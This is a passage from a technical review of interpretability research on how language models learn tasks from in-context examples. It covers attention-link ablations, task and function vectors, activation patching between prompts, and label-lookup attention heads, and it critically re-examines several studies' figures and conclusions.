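| country's capital | neighbours | 88, 41, 80 | 90, 78, 89 | 89, 80, 89 |
| capitalization | all outputs | 99, 55, 97 | 100, 16, 97 | 100, 34, 90 |

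"Neighbours" means that each input can attend to the previous input, and each output to the previous output. The query counts as the last input. "All outputs" means that each output can attend to every earlier output. With only 100 test items per task, differences of a few points mean little.

Bakalova and colleagues chose the links based on their results in the smallest model, and the same links worked in the two larger ones. In the larger models, the simple route does much better on the capitals task but even worse on the capitalization task. This may be because a single pair such as "mousse, Mousse" looks very much like copying, and several capitalized outputs in a row make the difference clearer.

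Some other links would also work. For capitals in the smallest model, accuracy rose from 41% to 81% when inputs could attend to earlier inputs, and to 82% when they could attend to earlier outputs instead. Bakalova and colleagues chose the input-to-input links because they create fewer possible paths and are easier to interpret. For capitalization, only output-to-output links helped.

Information passes between examples mostly in the lower half of the layers, and from the outputs to the final separator mostly in the middle and upper layers. Bakalova and colleagues call these two stages contextualization and aggregation. Earlier work had identified many of the attention heads involved in aggregation as the source of task vectors, which carry a task from one prompt to another.

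Contextualization also helps in small transformers that learn linear regression from examples. Bakalova and colleagues trained these from scratch with some links missing, so the models could learn to compensate. With only the simple route, shallow models still did much worse than the full transformer. Adding links among the inputs and among the outputs raised their performance to match it.

### What the links carry

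A variation on the cutting method shows what kind of information a link carries. Instead of random words, the second prompt contains pairs that keep some properties of the original pairs but not others. In the smallest model, Bakalova and colleagues used this prompt to replace what the final separator receives from the output positions, leaving what it receives from the query unchanged.

| Pairs in the second prompt | Example | Result |
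|---|---|---|
| other correct pairs | Panama, Panama City | accuracy stays the same in all five tasks |
| right types, wrong relation | France, London | four tasks fail, but sports keeps over 90% of its accuracy |
| outputs of the wrong type | France, basket | all five tasks mostly fail |

The first row shows that the particular words in the examples don't matter. The final separator uses the output positions for information about the task, which any correct pairs can supply.

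In four tasks, the final separator depends on both the output text and information that the output position has taken from the input. If the output text were enough, "London" would work as well as "Paris" in the second row. The model also failed completely when random words replaced the inputs that the outputs attend to.

When the relation was wrong but the type was right, many of the model's wrong answers were still of the right type. In the capitals task, for example, it often named another city. The type of answer is therefore partly separable from the rule for choosing it, much as in the experiments on recognition and learning heads.

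The links between examples mainly carry type information. In the capitals task, replacing the earlier countries with random words in the input-to-input links lowered accuracy, but replacing them with other countries did not. This type information could help with a word like "Georgia", which is also the name of a US state. It reaches the answer both through the query and through the outputs of later examples. The output-to-output links carry the type of the outputs and sometimes the task itself.

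Bakalova and colleagues also tested the last step in Cho and colleagues' account, in which the model looks for examples similar to the query. They replaced the keys at the output positions, or the attention queries at the final separator, with those from a different prompt for the same task. If the model selected examples by their similarity to the query, this should have disrupted the selection. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five tasks, so the values must carry the relevant information.

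The two results may differ because the tasks differ. A similar film review is a good guide to the sentiment of a new one, but knowing the capital of a neighbouring country doesn't help to name the capital of Germany. In sentence classification, some attention does match the query's class, as a later section describes.

### A mechanism for tolerating wrong labels

The exception in the sports task suggests how random labels could do so little harm. If the final separator needs only the information that the inputs are athletes and the outputs are sports, a wrong sport in an example is as useful as the right one. The model can supply the new athlete's sport from what it learned in pretraining. In the capitals task, however, the wrong pairing makes the model answer incorrectly.

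On this account, tolerance for wrong labels depends on the task, which would fit the large differences between datasets that Yoo and colleagues measured. This account also locates the tolerance in one set of links, which randomizing the labels in the prompt text cannot do.

However, this evidence comes from one task in one small model, and that task differs from the others in more than one way. There are few sports, so a randomly chosen sport will sometimes be correct, while a randomly chosen capital almost never will. Piao and colleagues used the same difference in the number of possible outputs to explain their results on shuffled audio labels. The model may also have too little information about some athletes to detect that a pair is wrong. None of the five tasks is among the classification datasets behind the random-label result, so it is unclear whether the mechanism applies to sentiment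 or topic labels.

### Examples that fit two tasks

Some English verbs, such as "put" and "spread", have the same form in the present and the past, so an example that uses one fits copying as well as it fits the past-tense task. Bakalova and colleagues replaced some of the normal examples with ones that use such verbs and measured accuracy on ordinary verbs, where the two tasks give different answers.

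| Ambiguous examples out of ten | Full model | Simple route | With neighbour links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 98% | 80% | 93% |
| 7 | 95% | 56% | 68% |

With seven ambiguous examples, the full model loses little accuracy, but the simple route's accuracy drops to 56%, and most of the simple route's errors are copies of the query.

A Bayesian learner would identify the past tense task from these prompts. The pair "put, put" is about equally likely under both tasks, so it adds almost nothing to the log odds, like the input (0, 0) in the arithmetic experiment. A single "give, gave" rules out copying. The simple route seems to behave more like a vote, with seven examples counting for copying and three for the past tense.

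The full model must therefore use links between examples to settle the matter, and Bakalova and colleagues considered two ways this could work:

- The ambiguous examples receive information from the clear ones, so that the state at the second "put" comes to represent the past tense instead of copying.
- The clear examples receive information from the ambiguous ones, and their states change in a way that lets them outweigh the misleading examples.

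To decide between them, the researchers again replaced what the final separator receives, but only from the ambiguous examples or only from the clear ones. The replacement states came from prompts in which all ten examples were ambiguous or all ten were clear, so they could not contain information from the other kind of example.

| Replaced examples | Replacements from an all-ambiguous prompt | Replacements from an all-clear prompt |
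|---|---|---|
| the seven ambiguous ones | 90% | 94% |
| the three clear ones | 2% | 46% |

Accuracy without any replacement was 90%. If task information had to pass from the clear examples to the ambiguous ones, the replacements in the top left cell should have lowered accuracy, because they come from a prompt with no clear examples. They had no effect, which counts against the first hypothesis. Some information may still pass this way, but the answer doesn't depend on it.

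The bottom right cell supports the second hypothesis. Accuracy there falls by almost half, even though the replacements come from a prompt that demonstrates the past tense perfectly. The ambiguous examples had no effect on these replacements, so a clear example evidently has to be processed alongside misleading ones before it can outweigh them. The 2% in the bottom left is expected, since those replacements leave nothing in the prompt that points to the past tense.

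Inserting states from another prompt seems unlikely to do damage by itself here, because replacements from other correct prompts did no harm in the normal versions of the tasks. A closer check would take the replacements from another prompt with seven ambiguous and three clear examples. The experiment also doesn't show whether the clear examples' signal for the past tense becomes stronger or whether they gain a new signal against copying.

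### The role of separators

The separators before the final one are not part of the routes for the normal tasks. When Bakalova and colleagues cut every link involving these separators and left the rest of the model intact, accuracy with ten examples fell by at most 8 points in the smallest model and 5 points in the larger ones.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*. They divided the tokens of the demonstrations, apart from the labels, into three types. Template tokens are the fixed parts of the layout, such as "Article:" and "Answer:". Stopwords are punctuation marks and common words like "the" and "of". Content tokens are the remaining words of the inputs. In their experiments, the model processes the whole prompt normally, except that the query cannot attend to tokens of a chosen type.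 The query can always attend to the labels and the instruction.

The main tests used four demonstrations on six classification datasets. Bai and colleagues counted line breaks as both template tokens and stopwords, so they hid them along with either type. In an appendix to the full version of the paper, they repeated the tests with the line breaks visible. These are the average accuracies for Llama 33B:

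| Hidden from the query | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 81.6% |
| content | 80.1% |
| stopwords | 80.6% |
| stopwords and line breaks | 77.3% |
| template words | 72.4% |
| template words and line breaks | 48.9% |

(A caption in the appendix says that the line breaks were hidden in these extra tests too, but the scores make sense only if they were visible, as the main text says.)

Hiding the content words barely changes accuracy, even though they make up most of the prompt. Hiding the template words and line breaks together brings accuracy below the 54.6% the model reaches with no demonstrations, but hiding either alone lowers it much less. The two seem to carry overlapping information, as in the toy circuit where either component is enough. The large drop in the last row therefore shouldn't be attributed to words like "Answer:" alone.

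The content words still matter indirectly. When Bai and colleagues deleted them from the prompt instead of only hiding them from the query, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 70.4% for Llama 33B and from 72.8% to 54.9% for Llama 7B. The states that the query can attend to must therefore contain information from the content words, added while the model processed the demonstrations. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the template and stopword positions, but the labels were visible in both versions, so the label positions could have carried the same information.

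The wording of the template also matters. Replacing "Article" and "Answer" with random letter strings lowered Llama 33B's accuracy to 68.2% when the strings stayed the same across examples, and to 64.2% when they differed. Llama 7B's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 15.5% even when the strings stayed the same.

These results conflict less with those from Gemma-2 than they first appear to, because the two methods remove different things:

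| | Bakalova and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What replaces the separator's state | its state in a prompt with the same layout but random words | nothing |
| What is lost | information about these particular examples | that information and the layout |
| Which positions lose it | all positions that attend to separators | only the query and what follows it |
| Separators | tabs and line breaks | words such as "Answer:" and line breaks |

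The normal and corrupted Gemma-2 prompts share their layout, so patching between them cannot detect what the layout contributes. If the separators mainly signal that an answer comes next, hiding them should do a lot of harm, and swapping in separators from a random-word prompt should do almost none. Wang and colleagues' label states failed without the formatting, which also fits this explanation because the model no longer produced labels at all.

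The same difference in method affects the comparison with Cho and colleagues, who cut attention links without replacing them, so the damage could come partly from losing the layout. Bakalova and colleagues make this point, but add that it doesn't refute the earlier account, because the prompts differ. A word like "Label:" may be a better place than a tab to store a summary of the input.

The model may also make a difference. In the newer Gemma-3 4B, average accuracy on three datasets was 81.4% when Bai and colleagues hid the template words and line breaks, compared with 85.6% when they hid the content instead. Two rows of these results are identical to the last digit, which may be a copying error, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution.

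Separators can carry information about the task as well as the layout. On RTE, Llama 33B scored 71.8% when the query could attend to the template but not the labels or inputs, compared with 58.1% without demonstrations. Llama 7B scored 40.7% in the same test, which is worse than guessing.

In Gemma-2, too, the separators matter more when the examples give less information about the task. With a single example, cutting the separators' links lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 80% to 62% on capitals and from 62% to 41% on the past tense. When seven of ten verbs were ambiguous, cutting the links lowered accuracy from 95% to 85%. Bakalova and colleagues had to add several links through the separators to bring the simple route back to 90% on those prompts.

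## Moving task information between prompts: one position or all output positions

The Gemma-2 experiments blocked information routes within a prompt. Patching can also move task information from one prompt to another, but results differ on how much has to be moved. In some experiments, a single vector was enough, while in another, the patch had to cover nearly twenty positions.

### One vector at the last position

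Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". The model's hidden state at the final arrow can depend on both the examples and the query. To get a vector that depended only on the examples, they replaced the query with an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and saved the state at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without any examples and overwrote the arrow's state with the saved one, which they call a task vector.

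The experiments covered seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and 18 tasks with one-token answers. The patched models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10% to 20% without examples or a patch.

In those runs, nothing in the prompt pointed to a different task. Hendel and colleagues therefore also inserted the vector into a prompt whose examples demonstrated a conflicting task:

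| Examples in the prompt | Inserted vector | Accuracy on the prompt's task, no patch | Accuracy on the vector's task, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| next letter | capital letter | 92% | 77% |
| last item of a list | first item | 95% | 78% |
| past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly did the vector's task, even though it could still attend to examples of the other task. One position was enough because it was the last position, where the model predicts its answer. By the middle layers, that position can have collected information from every example. The test therefore shows that task information is available at the end of the prompt, but not which parts of the examples that information came from.

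Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring task information to the last position. They gave the model examples with shuffled outputs and replaced one head's output at the last position with its average over correct prompts. If the probability of the right answer rose, the head carried useful information about the task. In GPT-J, they picked the ten heads with the largest effects across many tasks. For each task, they summed these heads' average outputs to get a function vector, which they added to the state at the last position about a third of the way through the layers.

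These are average accuracies on six tasks, in percent, for queries that each model answered correctly with ten normal examples:

| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

A function vector works much better when the prompt also contains shuffled examples, which added another 33 points in GPT-J. These examples still show the kind of input, the kind of output and the layout, so the vector doesn't replace everything that examples provide.

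The chosen heads attend mainly to the example outputs. This fits the label-anchor experiments but is ambiguous in the same way, because the states at those positions can also contain information from the inputs. The selection method also favours such heads, because the shuffled prompts already contain the right inputs and outputs, and a head scores highly mainly if it supplies the pairing that shuffling removes.

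Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continues "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector it writes "tous les jours". Some vectors can be combined. To get the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "capital of the first item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". GPT-J was right 60% of the time with the combined vector, compared with 32% when given ten examples of the task. For antonyms, the same method did worse than the examples, with 7% against 25%.

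### Whether the vector is just a list of likely answers

Some function vectors carry information about the kind of output a task requires, but the words they make most likely are not enough to specify the task. Todd and colleagues converted the vectors into word probabilities and found that the vector for capitals favours city names such as Moscow and Paris, while the one for plurals favours plural nouns. They then built new vectors that favoured the same 100 top words. For antonyms, accuracy without examples fell from 48.2% with the original vector to 4.8% with the rebuilt one. For capitals, it fell from 83.2% to 58.1%.

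Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that a function vector can produce correct answers that the logit lens doesn't find. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer to show which words that state favours. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, using the average difference between a model's states with and without examples as the vector. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector gave the right answer more than 10% of the time, but the lens had the right word among its top ten for at most 10% of items at any layer. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with the vector reached 88%, while the lens never got above 5.6%.

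These lens readings came from runs without the vector, so they only show that the model had not already worked out the answer in a readable form. Nadaf also applied the lens to runs with the vector. In one Mistral model, the reading for the colours of objects rose from 1.2% to 91.8%, but for capitals in Llama it stayed below 8%. The Llama result is strange if the model was answering correctly, because at the final layer the lens gives the model's actual next-word probabilities. The scoring may partly explain this. An answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the generated text, which was up to five tokens long for this task, whereas the lens reading used only the answer's first token.

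A small neural network trained on the states recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations, so those states contained the information in a form that the logit lens can't decode. Failing to find the answer with the logit lens is therefore poor evidence that a position has no role in the task.

### Rules that need several examples

One example of a country and its capital is almost enough to identify the task. An arbitrary boundary between two categories takes more examples, because each one rules out only some of the possible boundaries. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, tested this by having the model answer 1 if a string of random letters had more than five characters and 0 otherwise. LLaMA-7B needed more than seven examples to get above 80% accuracy. With a single task vector from the end of the prompt, its accuracy was near chance.

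Zheng and colleagues then patched all the example answer positions at once, in a target prompt with the same number of examples but different strings and random labels. This restored part of the accuracy, and patching more examples restored more of it. They concluded that each example forms its own "rule vector" at its answer position.

*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the expanded version of the work, calls these local task vectors and covers more tasks and models. The table gives LLaMA-7B's accuracy in percent at the best layer for each kind of patch. "Averaged" means the single vector is an average over many prompts.

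| Task | Normal prompt | Single vector | Single vector, averaged | All answer positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| string length, only the letters a and b | 79 | 49 | 63 | 66 |
| string length, mixed letters | 80 | 55 | 56 | 65 |
| digit of 5 or more | 69 | 63 | 57 | 65 |
| second number at least as large as the first, 16 examples | 67 | 53 | 49 | 55 |
| country's capital | 86 | 83 | 92 | 80 |
| antonym | 86 | 75 | 79 | 81 |

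Patching all the answer positions works better than patching one position on the string tasks, but it restores only about half of the normal prompt's advantage over guessing. Neither patch has much effect on the comparison of two numbers. Some other models don't follow this pattern. Vicuna-7B, for example, scored 80% on the number comparison with the averaged single vector, compared with 58% with its normal prompt.

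The comparison also gives the answer positions an advantage. Zheng and colleagues inserted the single vector into a prompt without examples, but they inserted the answer-position states into a prompt with randomly labelled examples. Those examples show that the answer should be 0 or 1. When the single vector failed, the model often answered with something other than 0 or 1, which suggests that it lacked the set of possible labels as well as the rule. Todd and colleagues' function vectors also worked much better with shuffled examples in the prompt than without examples. Inserting the single vector into the random-label prompt would be a fairer test.

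When states are inserted at the answer positions of the target prompt, each one is next to an unrelated string. If these states held only "0" or "1", the examples would still be randomly labelled, and the model could only guess. Its accuracy is above chance, so the states must also carry information about the original strings.

Zheng and colleagues looked for this information directly. In the early layers, the states at the answer positions separated by the length of the preceding string, most clearly at layer 2. Removing the ten dimensions that best encoded length hurt performance a lot in the early layers but little from about layer 13. They infer that the later states hold a more abstract version of the rule. Another possibility is that much of the needed information has already reached the last position by then, since patches at the answer positions worked best in layers 6 to 10.

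The tasks also differed when the researchers erased answer positions. Accuracy on capitals did not fall much until every answer was erased, while accuracy on string length fell gradually with each one, as expected if each example supplies part of the rule.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found another kind of task that a single vector can't handle. They mixed two opposite rules, so that "a" becomes "A" but "B" becomes "b". With ten examples, LLaMA-7B switched the case correctly every time. A task vector reached 91% and 99% accuracy on the two directions separately, but only 55% on the mixture, where the model produced the right letter but often in the wrong case.

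They argue that a task vector acts like one demonstration blended from all the others. In a simplified transformer, a single demonstration with input a and output b gives the model the rule

```
W = b aᵀ,   so that   W x = b (aᵀx)
```

Every answer is then a multiple of the same vector b. A two-way task requires Wx = y and Wy = x, so x and y must both be multiples of b, which is possible only if y = x or y = −x. Copying fits the case y = x, and the task vector scored 98% on it. Antonyms, which Dong and colleagues liken to y = −x, were the other exception, at 73% compared with 83% for the full prompt. The proof covers only the simplified model, and LLaMA-7B did poorly on some of the other two-way tasks even with normal examples, so the letter-case result is the clearest evidence.

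### Patching every output position

Cheng and Zhang tried to locate the task among the examples themselves instead of at the end of the prompt. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, with five examples per prompt and these eight tasks:

| Task | Input | Output for a sample input |
|---|---|---|
| uppercase | common word | cat → CAT |
| first letter | common word | cat → c |
| repeat word | common word | cat → cat cat |
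| length | common word | cat → 3 |
| doubling | number from 1 to 50 | 5 → 10 |
| sentiment | emotional word | happy → positive |
| antonym | adjective | happy → sad |
| pattern completion | alternating letters | A B A B A → B |

For each source task, the researchers ran ten prompts and averaged the states at each position across the prompts. They then inserted these averages into prompts for another task.

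The main result concerns uppercase as the source and repeat word as the target. The target prompt's examples look like "cat → cat cat", so a transfer means that the model answers a new word in capitals. With patches at layer 8 and 50 runs per condition, the rates were:

| Positions replaced | Transfer |
|---|---|
| all example positions | 96% |
| output positions | 94% |
| input positions | 0% |

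The difference between 96% and 94% is one run in 50. Patching both sides of the last example alone never transferred the task.

The "output positions" include the word "Output" and its colon as well as the answer. Cheng and Zhang count about 19 of them in five examples, which matches two formatting tokens per example plus an average of 1.8 tokens for a capitalized answer word. The patch therefore also moves the states of formatting tokens, which were important in the experiments on label anchors and template tokens.

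Transfer depended strongly on the layer when the patch covered all the example positions:

| Layer patched | Transfer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 8 | 96% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 12 | 30% |
| 14 | 18% |
| 16 | 10% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 24 | 5% |

(Cheng and Zhang give ten runs for each layer except layer 8, but ten runs can't produce rates like 5% or 18%.)

They think the examples build up the task information by about layer 8, the query collects it over the next few layers, and the model has settled on the task by layer 16. The decline after layer 8 and the order of the two stages in Gemma-2 both fit this explanation. The low rates in the earliest layers may have a simpler cause. States there still mostly represent individual words, and an average over ten different words may not represent anything usable. The low rates therefore don't show that the output text lacks the task information.

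Three smaller models gave similar results with ten runs each. Transfer was 60% in Llama-3.2-1B, 90% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 40% in Gemma-2-2B. The best layer was about 30% of the way through each model.

### How many positions the patch needs

Cheng and Zhang also replaced random subsets of the output positions, using three task pairs with high transfer rates:

| Output positions replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | all (about 19) |
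|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer (%) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 90 |

States taken from source prompts with one to three examples also produced no transfer, while states from prompts with five examples produced 93% transfer. Cheng and Zhang conclude that each output position contributes necessary information.

But a partial patch also leaves some examples of the target task in place. If a patch replaces ten of 19 positions, the other nine still show repeated words. A model that combines evidence from all the examples would tend to stay with the original task until most of that evidence is gone. Measuring the margin instead of the transfer rate would show whether the probability of the capitalized answer was already rising after five or seven positions.

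Another of their results is hard to reconcile with a strict threshold. With five source examples, transfer averaged 33% for target prompts with one to five examples and 32% for those with eight. Unless the source states somehow covered all eight target examples, some of those examples must have stayed intact without reducing transfer.

### Why a single position failed

Cheng and Zhang's title says that single-position intervention fails, and it failed in all 28 layers in their tests. But they tested only the last token of the final example, the separator after it and the first token of the query, not the last token of the prompt, where Hendel and colleagues had succeeded. The two results are compatible because replacing the state at the end of one example leaves the other examples available to the model, whereas the model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, which comes after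 all the examples.

Cheng and Zhang suggest that function vectors work because averaging over prompts captures information from many positions. But their own single-position patches also used averages, so averaging can't explain the difference. Averaging isn't always necessary either. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, an unaveraged vector from the last position reached 83% on capitals, compared with 86% for the normal prompt.

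They also report that the query position is necessary, because adding noise to its first token in layers 0 to 14 made 53% to 100% of previously correct answers wrong. That token is part of the word the model has to transform. If the noise keeps the model from identifying the word, the model will fail even if its task information is intact, so this test gives no evidence about where the task is stored.

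### Why patching the inputs could not have worked

Uppercase and repeat word draw their inputs from the same list of 500 common words. A series of inputs such as "table, river, window" is equally likely under both tasks, so the input term in the log odds is zero. Cheng and Zhang take the 0% for input positions as evidence that the outputs carry the task, but even a model that relied heavily on inputs to recognise tasks would get 0% here.

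The input positions held some task information, because from the second example on they could attend to earlier outputs. The test shows that whatever they had picked up from those outputs by layer 8 couldn't outweigh the target task's own outputs, which were still in the prompt.

The 94% also doesn't show that the output words carry the task on their own, because by layer 8 an output position has had several layers to absorb the input before it. Zheng and colleagues could detect the length of the input string there by layer 2, and in Gemma-2 most of the tasks failed when the output positions lacked the information from their inputs. Cheng and Zhang did not block the transfer of this information, so their result supports a claim only about output *positions*. It is consistent both with a model that reads the task from the capitalized words alone and with one that compares each output with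 its input.

### What the format tests measure

Cheng and Zhang propose that the examples store a template for the output rather than an abstract task. To test this, they kept the operation the same and changed only the format. Transfer was 0% from "CAT" to "CAT." and, in the length task, from "5" to "five", but it was 90% from "cat cat" to "cat, cat".

A template account doesn't clearly predict these zeros. If the inserted states held the template "a word without a full stop", the model should have dropped the full stop. The extra token in each output may instead have misaligned the saved states, because it pushes every later example further along in the prompt. Shuffling the states among positions cut transfer for the main pair from 95% to 55%, so their order matters.

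They also argue that transfer requires outputs of the same length. Their evidence is a task in which the query gives a word and a number of repetitions. Transfer from the repeat-word task was 100% when the number was two and 0% when it was three or four. But with two repetitions both tasks have the same correct answer, so a model that ignored the patch would also score 100%. In an appendix, however, they cite doubling and length as a pair of tasks with equal output lengths but no transfer, and conclude that token counts don't explain the results.

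The tests with different sentiment labels are more informative:

| Source labels | Target labels | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| positive/negative | good/bad | 100% |
| good/bad | positive/negative | 95% |
| positive/negative | +/− | 55% |
| +/− | positive/negative | 25% |

Cheng and Zhang's scoring suggests that the patch moved the choice of label words, if a transfer means answering "positive" where the prompt's examples use "good". Both prompts demonstrate sentiment classification on the same kind of words and differ systematically only in their labels. Cheng and Zhang read the result in nearly the opposite way, as evidence of an abstract sentiment template that is separate from the label words. The label-word reading agrees with Tao and colleagues, who found that a model can work out an answer before choosing a label for it.

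### The full set of task pairs

The main pair is far from typical. Cheng and Zhang tested all 56 ordered pairs of tasks with ten runs each, patching every example position at layer 8. They report a mean transfer rate of 16.7%, but the rates in their own matrix add up to 690, which gives a mean of 12.3%. The choice of positions can't explain the difference, because they say that patching only the outputs gave slightly lower rates. Their summary of the distribution also has an error:

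| Transfer rate | Pairs reported | Pairs in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 7 | 7 |
| 10% to 49% | 10 | 6 |
| below 10% | 40 | 43 |
| total | 57 | 56 |

The mean isn't very meaningful, since many pairs can't be scored properly. With doubling as the source and uppercase as the target, the model would have to double a word. All seven pairs with doubling as the source have this problem and show 0% transfer. Uppercase into doubling shows 100%, but capitalizing a number doesn't change it, so the model only had to repeat the query. Cheng and Zhang propose that the asymmetry arises because uppercase has a more general template, but the scoring explains it without any templates. Pattern completion even shows 30% transfer into antonyms, although it's unclear what completing the pattern would mean for a word like "happy".

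The four tasks on common words avoid these problems because each is defined for every query. The mean transfer rate across their twelve pairs is 35%. The rate from uppercase into repeat word is 90%, but the rate from repeat word into uppercase is 0%. First letter shows no transfer to or from the other three tasks, even though it uses the same words and its outputs are short and regular. Moving information at the output positions can therefore be enough to change the task, but it wasn't for most of these pairs, and the template account doesn't predict which pairs will work.

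### A fairer test of the inputs

To find out whether input positions can carry a task, researchers would need two tasks with different kinds of input, the same labels, and queries that make sense under both. For example, one prompt could contain only restaurant reviews about the food, and the other only reviews about the service, with the labels "positive" and "negative" in the same order in both. The query might be "The soup was superb, but the waiter was rude." A model should answer "positive" if it has picked up the food task and "negative" if it has picked up the service task.

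The researchers would first check that the model gives these two answers without a patch. They would then patch the input positions, the output positions or both, using reviews of equal length and states from single prompts to avoid the problems with alignment and averaging. Before the first layer, patching the inputs is the same as swapping the reviews, so it should transfer the task completely. The researchers would measure how quickly that effect fades in later layers and whether patching the output positions starts to transfer the task instead. The label text is identical in both prompts, so any transfer from the output positions would have to come from information about the reviews. To test whether that information reached the label positions directly from the reviews, they would run the source prompt again with attention from the labels to the reviews blocked.

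## Separating what the input and the label each contribute in sentence classification

Patching an output position transfers both the label and whatever the position has absorbed from the input before it. Gao and Gao found a way to separate the two. Attention heads find a position by its key and copy its value. If the model uses the sentence for one and the label for the other, researchers can replace the keys and values separately and see which replacement changes the answer.

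They studied three base models: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. A typical prompt contains up to twelve short sentences from two classes, such as food and animals, with an arbitrary label after each:

```
The soup needs more salt. -> quil
A fox crossed the road. -> zorp
She ordered rice and beans. -> quil
The owl slept all day. -> zorp
He fried two eggs. ->
```

Nothing in pretraining links "quil" to food, so the model has to get the mapping from the prompt.

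### A lookup table inside the prompt

In Gao and Gao's account, the label positions work like a lookup table:

1. Attention heads in the middle layers carry the class of each sentence to the label after it. The state at the first "quil" then holds "food" as well as "quil".
2. At the final arrow, the model works out the class of the query, which is also food.
3. Heads in the upper layers, called readers, compare the query's class with the class stored at each label position. They attend most to the labels whose class matches and copy them.
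4. The last layers turn the copied labels into a prediction.

The class of the sentence is the key, and the identity of the label is the value.

### Exchanging the labels and swapping a sentence

To test this, Gao and Gao wrote pairs of prompts that differed in only one way. In one test, they swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, so the correct answer became the other label. In another, they kept the labels but replaced the sentence in one of six demonstrations with a sentence from the other class, so "quil" might now follow a sentence about an owl. They then copied keys or values at the label positions from the changed prompt into the original one.

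The table shows how much the margin changed in Qwen, in nats. The last two columns cover only the eight readers that distinguish the classes most sharply.

| Change to the prompt | Full effect | Patching label positions in layers 21–29 | Keys of eight readers | Values of eight readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| labels exchanged | −7.18 | 86% of the effect (values only) | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| one sentence from the other class | −2.87 | −2.35 | −0.55 | +0.10 |
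| one sentence from the same class | +0.08 | at most 0.06 either way | | |

(Patching the label positions in every layer reproduces the exchange by construction, so only patches limited to certain layers are informative.)

The label acts through the values and the sentence through the keys. For the sentence swap, the paper's text attributes the whole −2.35 to the keys, but its results table lists it under keys and values together. The eight readers give a cleaner comparison, in which the keys produce the effect and the values slightly reduce it.

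The sentence swap also shows that in Qwen, an output position carries information from its input and the model uses that information to answer, which Cheng and Zhang's patches left open. The label words are the same in both prompts, so anything the patch moves must have come from the sentence. The third row shows that the useful part of this information is the class, since replacing a sentence about soup with another sentence about food has little effect.

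The effect of swapping a sentence was much smaller in the other two models, at −0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and −0.23 in Llama. Gao and Gao say effect sizes differ between models by up to a factor of three, but here Qwen's is about nine times SmolLM3's and twelve times Llama's. The difference in prompts may explain some of this, since the test used 176 for Qwen and 432 for each of the others. In Llama, patching the label positions had an effect of −0.15 in layers 7–13, the same in layers 14–20, and almost none in earlier or later layers. Those patches moved keys and values together, so they show at which layers the model uses the class, but not whether it does so through the keys or the values.

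The −7.18 is also hard to reconcile with other numbers in the paper. Exchanging the labels should move the margin by about twice its original size, so the original margin should be about 3.6 nats. But the paper reports average margins of only 0.55 to 1.62 nats for Qwen on twelve-demonstration prompts with arbitrary labels. The shares carried by keys and values are therefore safer to compare than the raw effects.

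### Redirecting the readers

If the readers determine the answer by which labels they attend to, then redirecting their attention should reverse the answer. *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this in Mistral-7B, using film reviews with arbitrary labels.

Sun and colleagues first had to find the relevant attention heads. Ordinary patching needs a second prompt that lacks the behaviour, which is hard to write for in-context learning, so they used principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. When they converted the main components into words, those from the middle layers gave words such as "happy" and "sad", most clearly at layer 15, even though the labels were not sentiment words. They then shifted the output of one head at a time along such a direction and measured the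 effect on the correct label. About 5% of the heads had a noticeable effect.

These heads attend mostly to the labels, especially those that match the query. Swapping attention between the two labels in 20 heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 11%, while random swaps had almost no effect. A model that could no longer use the mapping would score about 50%, so 11% suggests that the model was usually giving the other label, as the lookup account predicts. Blocking the flow of information from the reviews to the labels also greatly reduced accuracy.

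Sun and colleagues call the component an input-label mapping, but "happy" and "sad" describe only the input. A mapping would also have to link one of them to "foo". The component looks more like the class that Gao and Gao found in the keys.

The reading is spread over many heads. Gao and Gao count about ninety of these heads, or readers, in Qwen, and removing any one of them causes a loss of at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty together causes a loss of 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads gives a gain of 0.02. This seems to be because each head can change the output only a little. No head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven. But doubling or quadrupling the output of three of the twenty readers did not make up for the loss of the other seventeen, so the seventeen must also supply something that the three lack.

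Another 24 heads counteract the model's tendency to predict the label that appeared most recently. The readers favour recent labels, and without this correction the average margin nearly triples, but the model becomes biased towards whichever label came last. Similar heads may help explain why results like Liu's depend so much on the position of one example.

### Why a label has to repeat

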